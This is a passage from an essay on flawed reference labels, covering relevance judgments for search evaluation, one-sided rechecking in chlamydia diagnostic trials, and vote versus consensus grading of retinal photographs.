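Much of the disagreement came from the queries. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one judge imagined somebody whose sibling has the condition and who wants to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader with medical knowledge who wanted only the specific types, and rejected nearly everything else. Both readings are sensible. For "is cdg airport in main paris", the judges agreed on what a perfect answer would contain but not on whether a passage that only places the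 airport near Paris deserves any credit. These items are arguable because the standard does not specify what the searcher wanted.

The rankings were still similar, with a mean tau of 0.88 using only the new judges' labels and 0.90 when the original judge's labels were included. So Voorhees's result also holds for shorter documents, finer grades and vaguer queries.

Many of the older systems barely moved in the ranking under the new labels, while those that use a large language model to order the results, or that learned from such a model, moved most. One setup, in which GPT-4o reordered the results of BM25, a classic keyword method, dropped significantly. Some pairs of systems changed places frequently even though their scores were far apart. A tau of 0.9 over a field that includes many old keyword systems is therefore little help to anyone choosing between two current systems.

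Parry and colleagues suspect that years of tuning on the same collection have fitted systems to one judge's reading of each query. This is plausible, but other causes could also explain their data. They themselves suggest a different cause for the GPT-4o result, which is that such models are sensitive to the order in which they receive the documents.

They also measured how well a person would score as a search engine. They sorted the passages by the new judges' grades and scored that order against the original labels using nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing the highest-graded passages at the top of the first ten results. Averaging the two new judges' grades gave 0.81. The best systems, RankGPT and RankZephyr, which use language models to order the results, reach 0.78 to 0.80.

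With only 43 queries, these scores are uncertain by at least five points either way, so the collection can no longer separate the best systems from each other or from the new judges. Parry and colleagues conclude that a test collection can expire. They suggest that a score above 0.81 might indicate fitting the labels too closely, although they know of no system that has scored that high. For a buyer, a system at 0.83 would not be clearly better than one at 0.80, because it might only be a closer fit to the sort of reader the original judge had in mind.

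### When a language model writes the labels

A language model can label far more documents than any team of assessors could. In 2024, participants in a workshop at SIGIR, the main conference on search research, used models to reproduce the judgements of TREC's Deep Learning tracks. Ian Soboroff of NIST gave the keynote, and its published version, *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), advises against using model-generated labels for TREC-style evaluations.

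If a model's mistakes are random, its cheap labels for thousands of queries would rank systems better than careful labels for 43. The usual evidence for using model labels is that they put systems in a similar order to human labels. Given the health-search results, that evidence should have to meet a high bar, and it should hold among the best systems as well as across the whole field.

The bigger problem is that a model's mistakes are unlikely to be random. A model that can label documents can also rank them. If the same model did both, it would get a perfect score, and a better search engine would lose credit wherever it was right and the labelling model was wrong. Systems trained on the labelling model's output, or on that of a closely related model, would get part of the same advantage. Adding queries would not remove this advantage, because it favours the same systems each time. Human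 labels have the same problem in principle, but few search engines copy the human assessor's judgments so closely.

Parry and colleagues' results show that the positions of rankers built on language models depend most on who did the judging, which makes the choice of judge especially risky when evaluating them. The study did not test model-written labels.

### One archivist reads his emails again

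So far each new verdict has come from a different person. Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman, who had re-read the Legal Track's overturned labels, later tested how far one expert agrees with himself. Roger Christman, an archivist at the Library of Virginia, had classified 401,960 emails from the administration of Governor Tim Kaine. He made up to three decisions on each one:

- whether it fell under a legal hold connected with the Virginia Tech shooting;
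- if not, whether it was an archival record;
- if it was a record, whether to restrict it or open it to the public.

Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, asked him to re-read 2,798 of the emails at least two years later, without seeing his earlier decisions. His two readings differed on 901. Two months later, after reviewing more than ten thousand other emails in between, he read those 901 again, also blind. The gold label was the verdict from his first two readings where they agreed, and from his third where they differed.

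Cormack and Grossman used these labels to compare Christman's original work with a computer-assisted method. The software starts from a query, shows the reader the emails most likely to be relevant, learns from each verdict and picks the next ones. It stops when relevant emails have become rare, then classifies everything it showed before a certain point as relevant and everything after that point as not relevant. A second reading settles any email that the software and the reader classified differently. The experiment simulated this process, using Christman's first reading as the reader's verdicts and his second reading as the tie-breaker.

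| Decision | First reading: recall, precision | Computer-assisted: recall, precision | Emails to read: by hand, computer-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hold | 97%, 91% | 96%, 96% | 401,960, 40,522 |
| Archival record | 89%, 84% | 90%, 89% | 381,819, 332,410 |
| Restricted record | 98%, 75% | 95%, 80% | 146,594, 38,048 |
| Average | 95%, 83% | 93%, 88% | 310,196, 136,993 |

The five-point gain in average precision was statistically significant, but the small loss of recall was not. (The article's statement that no difference exceeds 0.5% does not fit its own tables.) The gain calls for some caution, though, because the computer-assisted method had the benefit of Christman's second reading, which also helped determine the gold labels, while his original work relied on a single reading. A manual review with a well-chosen second look might have gained precision too.

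The saving in effort is more convincing, at least for the legal hold, where the method needed about a tenth of the reading. For archival records it saved only 13%, because a large share of those emails were records and a person still has to read everything the method finds.

### Why 901 out of 2,798 is not an error rate

Cormack and Grossman sampled the archive unevenly, so dividing 901 by 2,798 does not show that Christman gets 32% of his emails wrong. For each of the three decisions, they took 200 emails from each of four groups, which they call "modes of disagreement", so small groups of difficult emails make up as much of the sample as huge groups of easy ones. They added a few hundred more emails after finding a clerical error.

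Estimating a rate for the archive requires weighting each sampled email by the number of emails it represents. If one in 500 emails in a group was sampled, each sampled email from that group counts 500 times, and if half were sampled, each counts twice. With those weights, Christman's first two readings differ on about 1% of emails for the legal hold, 21% for archival records and 8% for restricted records.

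Even these rates measure how often he disagreed with himself. When two of his readings differ, only one can conflict with the gold label, and his third reading matched the first about as often as it matched the second. His original decisions on archival records therefore differ from the gold labels for roughly one email in ten.

Those decisions were not necessarily label errors. Christman said afterwards that it had been "a challenging review", and Cormack and Grossman take this to mean that many of the disagreements came from emails that were hard to classify rather than from slips. Like the Topic Authority who reversed some of her own rulings, he may have been choosing between two defensible answers. Nobody compared the disputed emails with a written standard for archival records, so we can't tell from one man's three readings whether his decisions were errors or defensible choices.

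### Is 65% a ceiling?

Cormack and Grossman wrote partly to answer Voorhees's journal article, which called 65% recall at 65% precision a "practical upper bound on retrieval performance" because humans agree with one another at that level. If she was right, a vendor who reports 80% recall and 80% precision has either cheated or been unusually lucky.

The ceiling depends on the sample. If two judges accept the same number of documents and their overlap is *J*, each has a recall and precision of 2*J*/(1 + *J*) when measured against the other. An overlap of 0.48, close to what Voorhees found on the re-judged documents, gives 65%. The pool-wide overlaps of 0.30 and 0.35 would give 46% and 52%. The overlaps between Christman's two readings were 0.81 on the legal hold and 0.60 on archival records, which give 89% and 75%. The ceiling would therefore have to be calculated separately for each task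 and each set of judges.

The more basic flaw in the reasoning is that two people who both make mistakes will agree with each other less often than either agrees with the truth. The two bystanders at the junction agreed on 58% of cars, the supposed limit, but a traffic camera that was always right would agree with each of them on 70%.

Cormack and Grossman tested this on the TREC-4 data, using the new assessors' verdicts in place of the reader's and scoring them against the topic author's labels. If the new assessors had read every document, they would have averaged 57% recall and 69% precision. With the computer-assisted method and a second opinion on disputed documents, the same verdicts gave 64% recall and 82% precision. So a system can score above the level at which people agree, although the average F1 of 0.69 is not far above 0.65.

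There is still a ceiling below 100%, because no system can reliably predict the judge's choice on an email she could have judged either way. But human agreement does not show where that ceiling is. The 0.81 for the Deep Learning collection measures how well two other people, taken together, predict the original judge, so it does not show the ceiling there either. A system could score above 0.81 by predicting her better than they do, without having memorised anything.

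### A perfect system against flawed labels

Cormack and Grossman also argue that a score near the top of the scale tends to measure how well a system reproduces the flaws in its gold labels. A small calculation supports their argument. Suppose each of 1,000 items has a right yes-or-no answer, but 50 of the gold labels are wrong.

| System | Truly correct | Score against the labels |
|---|---|---|
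| Perfect | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong on 30 items, scattered at random | 97% | about 92% |
| Wrong on 30 items, all among the 50 wrong labels | 97% | 98% |
| Wrong on all 50 items with wrong labels | 95% | 100% |

The perfect system ranks third. The top-scoring system is the least accurate of the four, and it ranks first because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels. That could easily happen if it had learned from labels by the same people.

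The claim depends on the systems sharing the labels' mistakes. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, and these errors are unrelated to a system's own, a system with true accuracy *a* has an expected score of 0.95*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*), or 0.05 + 0.9*a*. The scores change but the ranking holds, much as Voorhees found, and a true gap of ten points shows up as nine. At 70% true accuracy the expected score is 68%, a difference hardly anyone would notice. Label errors begin to dominate once the systems make about as few errors as the labels do.

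Recall can suffer much earlier if relevant documents are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 emails are relevant, and again 5% of the labels are wrong at random. Then five relevant emails are labeled non-relevant, and 495 non-relevant ones are labeled relevant. A perfect system returns the 100 relevant emails, which include only 95 of the 590 labeled relevant, so its measured recall is 16%. Cormack and Grossman argue that the same effect explains the jump in recall after the Legal Track's appeals. Because the sample stood for more than 700,000 non-relevant documents, they say, a false-positive rate well below 1% among first-pass reviewers is enough to account for the jump.

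The system that scores 98% in the table is worse than the one that scores 95%, but you could find this out only by judging the items again. You would have to include items where the 98% system agrees with the label, because all 30 of its mistakes are among them.

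## Chlamydia tests rechecked only where they disagreed

In the 1990s, medical researchers evaluating new tests for *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium, often retested only the specimens on which the new test disagreed with the old one, which supplied the gold label. They assumed that both tests were right whenever the two agreed.

The old test was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's swab. A positive culture is strong evidence of infection, but culture misses many infections, partly because the bacteria can die on the way to the laboratory. The new tests copy a stretch of the bacterium's genetic material until there is enough to detect. They found infections that culture missed, but because the gold labels came from culture, each of these infections counted as a false positive.

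The usual remedy was *discrepant analysis*. Researchers ran a further test on specimens that were positive on the new test but negative in culture. If the further test was also positive, they relabelled the patient as infected. They then rescored the new test against the revised labels. This is one-sided re-reading, much like the appeals in the Legal Track, but done with a laboratory test.

### An invented trial

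Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are infected. Culture detects 70 of them and has no false positives. The new test has a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 97%, so it is positive for 90 infected people and 27 uninfected ones. Suppose also that its sensitivity is the same for infections that culture detects and those that culture misses.

| Culture | New test | People | Actually infected |
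|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 63 | 63 |
| Positive | Negative | 7 | 7 |
| Negative | Positive | 54 | 27 |
| Negative | Negative | 876 | 3 |

Measured against culture, the new test has a sensitivity of 63/70, or 90%, which matches its true sensitivity. Its measured specificity is 876/930, or 94.2%, which is too low because 27 of its 54 apparent false positives are real infections.

The researchers now retest those 54 specimens. The retest is positive for 25 of the 27 real infections, but also for 9 of the 27 false alarms. These 34 people move into the infected group, which grows from 70 to 104. The new test was positive for 63 + 34 = 97 of those 104. The uninfected group shrinks from 930 to 896, and the new test was negative for 876 of those.

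| | Truth | Against culture | After the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 63/70 = 90% | 97/104 = 93.3% |
| Specificity | 97% | 876/930 = 94.2% | 876/896 = 97.8% |

The retest brought specificity closer to the truth, from 2.8 points too low to 0.8 points too high, but it moved sensitivity from correct to 3.3 points too high.

### Shared mistakes

Even a flawless retest would have left the sensitivity too high. It would have confirmed all 27 real infections and none of the false alarms, giving a specificity of 876/903, or 97.0%, and a sensitivity of 90/97, or 92.8%. But both tests missed three infected people, and because the tests agreed, nobody retested those three and they still count as uninfected.

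The rest of the error comes from the nine false alarms that the retest confirmed. A retest is likely to repeat the new test's mistakes when the two work in much the same way, and researchers often used a second DNA test that looked for a different stretch of the same bacterium's DNA. If stray DNA from another specimen has contaminated a swab, both tests can detect it. Running the new test again is even less informative. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* (a 2010 study of a laboratory's own DNA test), researchers reran the test on the disputed samples and got the same result every time, which would also happen if the test repeated its mistakes.

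In some of these cases, the correct label also depends on the standard. A patient who has just finished treatment may still carry DNA from dead bacteria. A positive DNA test is then wrong if the standard is a living infection, and a second DNA test will probably repeat the error. Both tests are right if the standard is the presence of the bacterium's DNA. A woman can also have the infection in her urethra but not her cervix, so the standard has to specify whether the label describes the swab or the patient.

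The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives a more extreme example. A new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A retest of the other nine, using a method that is always right, matches the new test on eight, which raises the apparent agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the people on whom they agree, so the new test is actually right about only 212 people, or 96.4%. Its sensitivity appears to be 90.9% against the older test and 97.8% after the retest, but is actually 86.3%.

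The revision can only raise the agreement, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse. FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise it. If a coin decided the nine disputes, half would be decided in the new test's favor on average, and its agreement would rise to about 98%.

### How large is the bias?

In *Discrepant analysis* (1999), the statistician Alula Hadgu argues that the method can greatly overestimate both sensitivity and specificity. He also calls it unscientific because a new test should have no part in deciding who has the disease. In the invented trial, a person with a negative culture could be counted as infected only if the new test was positive, so the new test partly determined the gold labels it was scored against. This second objection holds even when the resulting bias is small.

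Defenders of discrepant analysis could reply that culture alone gives biased scores too. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates Computed by Discrepant Analysis*, calculated both biases under conditions typical of chlamydia trials. They found that the bias in specificity after discrepant analysis is small and generally less than the bias from using culture alone. The sensitivity estimate is less dependable because, they found, its accuracy depends critically on whether culture's specificity is exactly 100% or slightly lower.

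To see why, suppose we change the invented trial so that culture wrongly labels a few uninfected people as infected, and the new test is correctly negative for all of them. The researchers recheck only specimens that are positive on the new test, so these people stay in the infected group and the new test appears to have missed them.

| Culture's false positives | Culture's specificity | New test's sensitivity against culture | After the retest |
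|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 85.1% | 89.8% |
| 9 | 99.0% | 79.7% | 85.8% |

With four false positives, the errors in the two directions almost cancel out, and the sensitivity after the retest is nearly right by luck. With nine, it is too low, though still closer to the true 90% than the sensitivity measured against culture. A researcher who doesn't know whether culture's specificity is 99.6% or 100% can't tell whether the sensitivity after the retest is about right or three points too high.

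Hadgu also rejected the claim that the bias in specificity is small. The size of the bias depends on how often the retest repeats the new test's mistakes. In the invented trial it repeated a third of them. If it had repeated all 27, the measured specificity would have been 876/878, or 99.8%, and the false-positive rate would have appeared to be 0.2% instead of 3%. A clinic that screens 10,000 people, 200 of them infected, would then expect about 22 false alarms but get 294. So the claim holds only when the retest is reasonably independent of the new test.

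McAdam (2000) notes in *Discrepant Analysis* that the problem is worse for sensitivity when infections are rare. If the tests in the invented trial had the same error rates but only 200 of 10,000 people were infected, the retest would confirm 50 real infections and 98 false alarms. The measured sensitivity would be 274/288, or 95.1%, and about a third of the people labelled infected would not have the infection.

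Lipman and Astles's *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that the bias usually favours the new test, and that its size and direction depend predictably on factors such as the new test's sensitivity and specificity. This is little help in correcting a score, because those are the quantities the trial is meant to measure.

The FDA advises against rescoring and recommends publishing the original counts, with any retests reported separately. The retests can show which test was right more often where the two disagreed, but not how accurate either test is overall. For an unbiased estimate, researchers would also have to recheck at least some of the samples on which the tests agreed, using the best available method. When no such method exists, the FDA recommends replacing the term "sensitivity" with "positive percent agreement", which makes it clear that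 the score measures agreement.

Some researchers follow this advice. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) reports further tests on disputed joint-fluid specimens but leaves the original scores unchanged. Others still revise their scores. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis* (2022) reports a sensitivity of 100% on urine "after discrepant resolution", for which the researchers sequenced DNA from the 11 disputed samples.

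### Combining several tests

Researchers can also replace culture with a better reference. A *composite reference standard* combines several imperfect tests under a rule they fix in advance. The new test must not be one of the combined tests, as Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of such methods. This meets Hadgu's objection, because the new test no longer affects the labels it is scored against.

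A common composite for chlamydia is the *patient-infected-status algorithm*. In its simplest version, each patient has four comparison results, which may come from different tests or specimens, and counts as infected if at least two are positive. Suppose each comparison test finds 80% of infections and wrongly flags 1% of uninfected people. If their errors are independent, the rule finds 97% of infections and wrongly flags about 6 uninfected people in 10,000.

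But the tests' errors may not be independent. If one infected person in ten carries too little of the bacterium's DNA for any of the four tests to detect, the rule will miss all of those people. A new test that also misses them would not be marked wrong, so its measured sensitivity could be 100% when its true sensitivity is 90%.

*Evaluation of the Performance of the Cobas CT/NG Test* (2019) compared four DNA or RNA amplification tests by scoring each against the others in turn. On men's urine, three of them had sensitivities of 98.3% to 99.2%. These figures show that the tests agree closely, but an infection that none of them could detect would not have lowered any score.

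The rule for deciding who is infected also matters. In *Use of Multiple Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests*, Martin, Nsuami and colleagues (2004) noted that it was unclear how many results should define an infected patient. The strongest evidence against the patient-infected-status algorithm comes from the simulations in *Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012). In one series of scenarios, none of the algorithm's 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity contained the true value. The estimates also shifted markedly when the share of infected people changed, though sensitivity should not depend on how common the infection is. The article recommends against using the algorithm to estimate sensitivity or specificity, although manufacturers had used it for figures in FDA-approved package inserts.

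### Estimating accuracy without a reference

*Latent class analysis* treats infection as unobserved and estimates each test's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among several tests, so researchers don't have to decide who is infected. The Dawid–Skene model estimates annotators' accuracy in the same way.

The bystanders at the junction show how this can work. Suppose there are three of them, each right about 70% of cars, with independent errors that are equally likely on red and on green. Give each bystander a margin, *m*, equal to the share of cars they get right minus the share they get wrong, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. For each pair, let *g* be the share of cars on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, here 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. With independent errors, *g* is the product of the pair's margins, so the first bystander's margin is

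*m*₁ = √(*g*₁₂ × *g*₁₃ / *g*₂₃) = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.16) = 0.4.

A margin of 0.4 means 70% accuracy, so we can work out how reliable the bystanders are without a camera. We have to assume they are right more often than wrong, because three people who were right only 30% of the time would agree just as often.

Now suppose that the first two bystanders stand side by side and tend to make the same mistakes. Each is still right 70% of the time, but they agree on 90% of cars, so *g*₁₂ rises to 0.8. The formula then gives an accuracy of about 95% for these two and about 59% for the third, even though all three are equally accurate. With two similar DNA tests and a culture, the formula could likewise overestimate the accuracy of the DNA tests and underestimate that of the culture.

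Researchers can allow for shared errors in the model, but the data may not contain enough information to estimate the added unknowns. Three tests with yes-or-no results can produce eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. If errors are independent, there are also seven unknowns: the share of people infected and each test's sensitivity and specificity. Allowing each pair of tests to share errors, separately for infected and uninfected people, adds six more. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (2024) addresses this problem in cancer screening with further assumptions, including that the reference test never gives a false positive.

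More tests help. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated* (2018) applied such models to five tests for campylobacter, a gut infection, in 623 patient samples. The best model allowed for correlated errors among three chemically similar tests. It estimated that culture was almost perfectly specific but only moderately sensitive, so using culture as the reference had made the other tests look worse than they were. This supports the original complaint about culture, although a good fit doesn't prove that a model is right. FDA warns that models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different accuracy estimates, and recommends reporting results from several.

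### Can a new test correct the old standard?

Researchers first trusted the DNA tests partly because the tests found most of the infections that culture found, so using them to show that culture is wrong might seem circular.

The philosopher Hasok Chang describes a similar development in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust early thermometers because these gave higher readings for things that felt hotter. Later, people used thermometers to correct touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading, and people had good reason to trust it over their hands.

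Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. People begin with a standard they accept without proof, use it to develop a better one, and then use the new standard to correct the old. If thermometers had usually contradicted touch, people would have had no reason to think they measured heat. But thermometers did not have to agree with touch every time, and people later came to trust them for what they added, such as consistent readings.

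The chlamydia tests fit this account fairly well. They agreed with culture often enough to be believable, and there was a good explanation for the infections culture missed, since dead bacteria don't grow. By 2000, Johnson, Green and colleagues were using urine and swabs from 3,639 men without symptoms to study whether the new tests could themselves serve as the reference (*Evaluation of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests as Reference Tests for Chlamydia trachomatis*).

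Hadgu's principle fits this history if it applies to scoring a test. Evidence from a new test can justify replacing culture, but researchers still need labels that don't depend on the new test's results to measure its accuracy.

### The same bias in text labels

Rechecking only the disagreements has the same effect when people check a text classifier. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the DESTINY project's book on evaluation, simulates this with 100 invented texts. Two simulated people label each text as relevant or not, and a third settles their disagreements. Each person has an 80% chance of being right about any text, and the classifier has a 76% chance.

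In the institute's single run, the classifier's true recall was 0.77, but its measured recall against the gold labels was 0.63. Measured recall rose to 0.79 when the simulation replaced every disputed label with the truth, and to 0.80 when a fourth simulated person relabelled the disputed texts instead. The institute concludes that the uncorrected score is too low and the corrected score too high, but says it doesn't fully understand the effect yet.

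This run alone is too small to show the optimism. Only 31 of the texts were truly relevant, so finding one more or one fewer changes the true recall by about three points. But the long-run averages calculated from the same settings support the institute's conclusion. The table assumes that 31% of texts are relevant, as in this run.

| Labels used for scoring | Recall in the institute's run | Long-run average |
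|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Original gold labels | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Disputes replaced with the truth | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Disputes relabelled by a fourth person | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The corrections still make the score of a single classifier more accurate, since 0.81 is closer to 0.76 than 0.65 is. They are much more misleading when two classifiers are compared. Suppose a second classifier is exactly as accurate as the first but makes its mistakes independently, and both are scored on the labels that the fourth person revised. The classifier whose disputes she rechecked averages 0.81 and the other averages 0.67, a 14-point lead that comes entirely from the choice of which texts to recheck.

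## Eye-disease grades decided by vote or by discussion

Doctors who grade photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, usually can't settle a disagreement with a different kind of test, as a laboratory can with a disputed swab. Instead, they can vote, hand the dispute to a senior colleague, or talk until they agree, and the method they choose can change the gold label.

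### How doctors grade a retinal photograph

*Diabetic retinopathy* is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, and it can lead to blindness. In England, graders study photographs of patients' eyes to decide who stays in routine screening and who needs closer monitoring or treatment (PHE Screening, *Diabetic eye screening software*, 2016).

Many studies use the five grades of the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale:

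| Grade | What the grader sees |
|---|---|
| None | No damage |
| Mild | Microaneurysms only |
| Moderate | More than microaneurysms, but less than severe |
| Severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina, or certain changes to the vessels |
| Proliferative | New blood vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina |

A microaneurysm is a tiny bulge in a vessel wall that looks like a red dot. *Testing a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* notes that it is the first visible sign of the disease. It is easy to overlook, and a speck of dust on the camera lens or a small haemorrhage can look much the same.

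Telling a microaneurysm from a haemorrhage matters because a single haemorrhage turns a mild case into a moderate one, and moderate is a common threshold for referral. The English scale, however, set out in *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, puts both lesions in its lowest grade of disease, so two graders using it who disagreed about a single red dot would still give the eye the same grade.

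### What a discussion changed

While testing a Google algorithm, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared eye-disease grades decided by vote with those decided by discussion, in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. The algorithm is now outdated, and clinics have since begun using automated graders, but the comparison of labels is still useful.

Three retina specialists each graded 1,958 photographs alone. They then reviewed every photograph they disagreed on, partly in live sessions, until all three agreed. The table compares their original majority vote with the final consensus on the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade fully.

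| Consensus grade | Photographs | Vote the same | Vote too low | Vote too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | 1,469 | – | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 118 | 25 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Proliferative | 16 | 15 | 1 | – |
| Total | 1,813 | 1,700 | 97 | 16 |

The vote matched the consensus on 94% of photographs, but it graded 80 of the 335 photographs with any retinopathy as healthy. The panel discussed only the photographs its members disagreed on, so in each of those 80 cases one specialist had presumably reported disease and then persuaded the other two, who had reported none.

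To find out what doctors miss, Krause and colleagues also took the majority vote of three ophthalmologists who were not on the panel. It differed from the consensus on 193 photographs, and a retina specialist gave a likely reason for each difference:

- In 69 cases the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, and the consensus grade was nearly always higher.
- In 39 cases the dispute was over an artefact such as dust. The ophthalmologists had usually graded too high, having taken the artefact for disease.
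- In 30 cases the two groups disagreed about whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. The consensus was higher in 16 of these and lower in 14.

The first two groups look like label errors, since someone can point to the dot or to the same speck of dust in other photographs. The third is less clear, because neither group of graders leaned consistently towards one answer. The specialist had to know both grades to explain the difference, so the re-read was not neutral.

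Some disputes came from the scale. A photograph centred on the middle of the retina may show many haemorrhages, but it doesn't show every quarter of the retina in full, so graders can't use the scale to tell whether the disease is moderate or severe. The specialists agreed on more precise definitions as they worked, and said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice.

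The specialists also found that they had been applying different rules for swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema). The protocol counted fatty deposits as a sign of swelling if they were within one disc diameter of the centre, but some specialists had used two. (The disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye.) They could therefore all have seen the photograph correctly and still given different answers. The discussion made the standard more specific, which a vote cannot do.

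### Doctors and algorithm against the consensus

Krause and colleagues then scored everyone on detecting moderate or worse retinopathy. The last column gives a weighted kappa for all five grades, in which a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist | 74–82% | 99% | 0.80–0.91 |
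| Specialists' vote | 88% | 99% | 0.91 |
| Each ophthalmologist | 75–76% | 98–99% | 0.80–0.84 |
| Ophthalmologists' vote | 84% | 98% | 0.87 |
| Algorithm | 97% | 92% | 0.84 |

(The article's text puts the lowest specialist at 0.82, but its table gives 0.80.)

Krause and colleagues concluded that the algorithm was about as good as an individual doctor. That is fair judging by kappa, but the algorithm made very different mistakes. Of the 210 photographs with moderate or worse disease, the algorithm missed six and the ophthalmologists' vote missed 34. The algorithm also raised 123 false alarms, against 31 for the vote. The team had set it to be sensitive, which suits a first screening. In 74 of the false alarms, it called a mild case moderate, and a single dot can decide between those two grades.

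The comparison also favoured the retina specialists, because each had helped to decide the labels they were scored on. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) describes a fairer design for 78 skin cases. It holds out one of three dermatologists at a time and scores both that doctor and the models against the other two. No doctor is then scored against their own labels, although two doctors provide a weaker standard than three.

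The measured benefit of sharper images depended on the choice of labels. The team's older model received photographs shrunk to 299 pixels a side, where a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less. At 779 pixels a side, it fills about seven. The team measured the improvement with the *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a random diseased photograph a higher score than a random healthy one. For retinopathy of any grade, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 on the consensus labels, but by only about 0.01 on the vote's labels. If two of the three specialists overlooked a microaneurysm, finding it didn't improve a model's score against the vote.

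The pattern didn't hold for moderate or worse disease, where sharper images alone helped more on the vote's labels (2.6 points) than on the consensus labels (1.8 points). The three versions of the model also ranked in the same order on both sets of labels, much as Voorhees would have predicted.

### Four ways to make one label

A single reader is the cheapest option, and nobody can sway her, but her mistakes and habits go straight into the labels. If she always overlooks faint dots, none of the labels will account for them.

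A majority vote removes mistakes that most readers don't share. If three readers each have a 25% chance of missing a lesion, independently, their majority misses it about 16% of the time. But voting raises the miss rate when most readers would miss the lesion. If each has a 60% chance of missing it, the majority misses it about 65% of the time.

A vote can also fail to produce an answer. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three ophthalmologists graded 1,001 eyes, and the researchers discarded any eye that received three different grades. Krause and colleagues found that graders disagreed more often when the eye had disease serious enough to refer, so this rule probably removes difficult diseased eyes and makes the test easier.

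When two readers grade each image and a senior arbiter settles disagreements, only the images they disagree on need a third reading. The arbiter can catch one reader's slip, but if both readers miss a lesion and so agree on the grade, the image never reaches her. She also settles every dispute according to her own habits, and if she knows who gave which grade, she may side with the colleague she trusts more. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that her label is just one more opinion, because another arbiter might have decided differently. That seems right for a borderline grade, but less so when she can show both readers a dot they overlooked.

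*Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* limited the arbiter's power by taking the median of the three grades. If the readers say "mild" and "severe" and the arbiter says "proliferative", the median is "severe". The arbiter can still affect the final grade, but can't move it outside the range set by the two readers.

Discussion is the only one of the four methods that lets a reader with good evidence correct a mistaken majority, but a confident or senior reader can also talk a correct majority out of its grade. Krause and colleagues did not measure deference, and their counts can't rule it out. In the 80 cases where a lone dissenter won, that reader may have read the image more accurately or had more seniority. Discussion may also bias grades towards disease, since it is easier to point at a dot than to prove that a retina has none. Of the 113 grades that discussion changed, 97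 became more severe.

Discussion to full consensus must also end in one grade, even when the photograph is ambiguous. Schaekermann, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, notes that some disagreements between observers may be impossible to resolve. If the specialists keep only the final grade, nobody can later tell those cases from the ones where someone missed a dot in the photograph.

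Whether researchers settle grades by vote or by discussion, the algorithm's output should not determine which photographs are regraded. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, photographs that the specialists had not adjudicated kept the grade that the algorithm and a regional grader had both given. The chlamydia trials had the same weakness.

### Repeating the whole procedure

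One way to compare these methods is to run each twice with different people. Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018) did this in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, at a Wisconsin reading centre where staff grade photographs for clinical trials. Readers with more than ten years' experience graded 129 eyes on a 12-step scale. The grades came from a single reader, a majority of three or more readers, or two readers with a senior adjudicator.

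Weighted kappa between the first and second runs was above 0.8 for all three methods, and highest for the vote. But the vote left 11% of eyes ungradable (about 14 eyes), against 1.5% (about two eyes) for the other two methods. If the lost eyes were the difficult ones, losing them partly explains the vote's higher kappa. Domalpally and colleagues recommended two readers with an adjudicator, which seems sensible for a trial that must avoid losing patients' data. A single experienced reader also did well, though readers with less practice might not.

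Whether a photograph is good enough to grade is also a judgement. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, an optometrist, an ophthalmologist and a retina specialist read 100 cases and agreed only 77% of the time on which ones were gradable.

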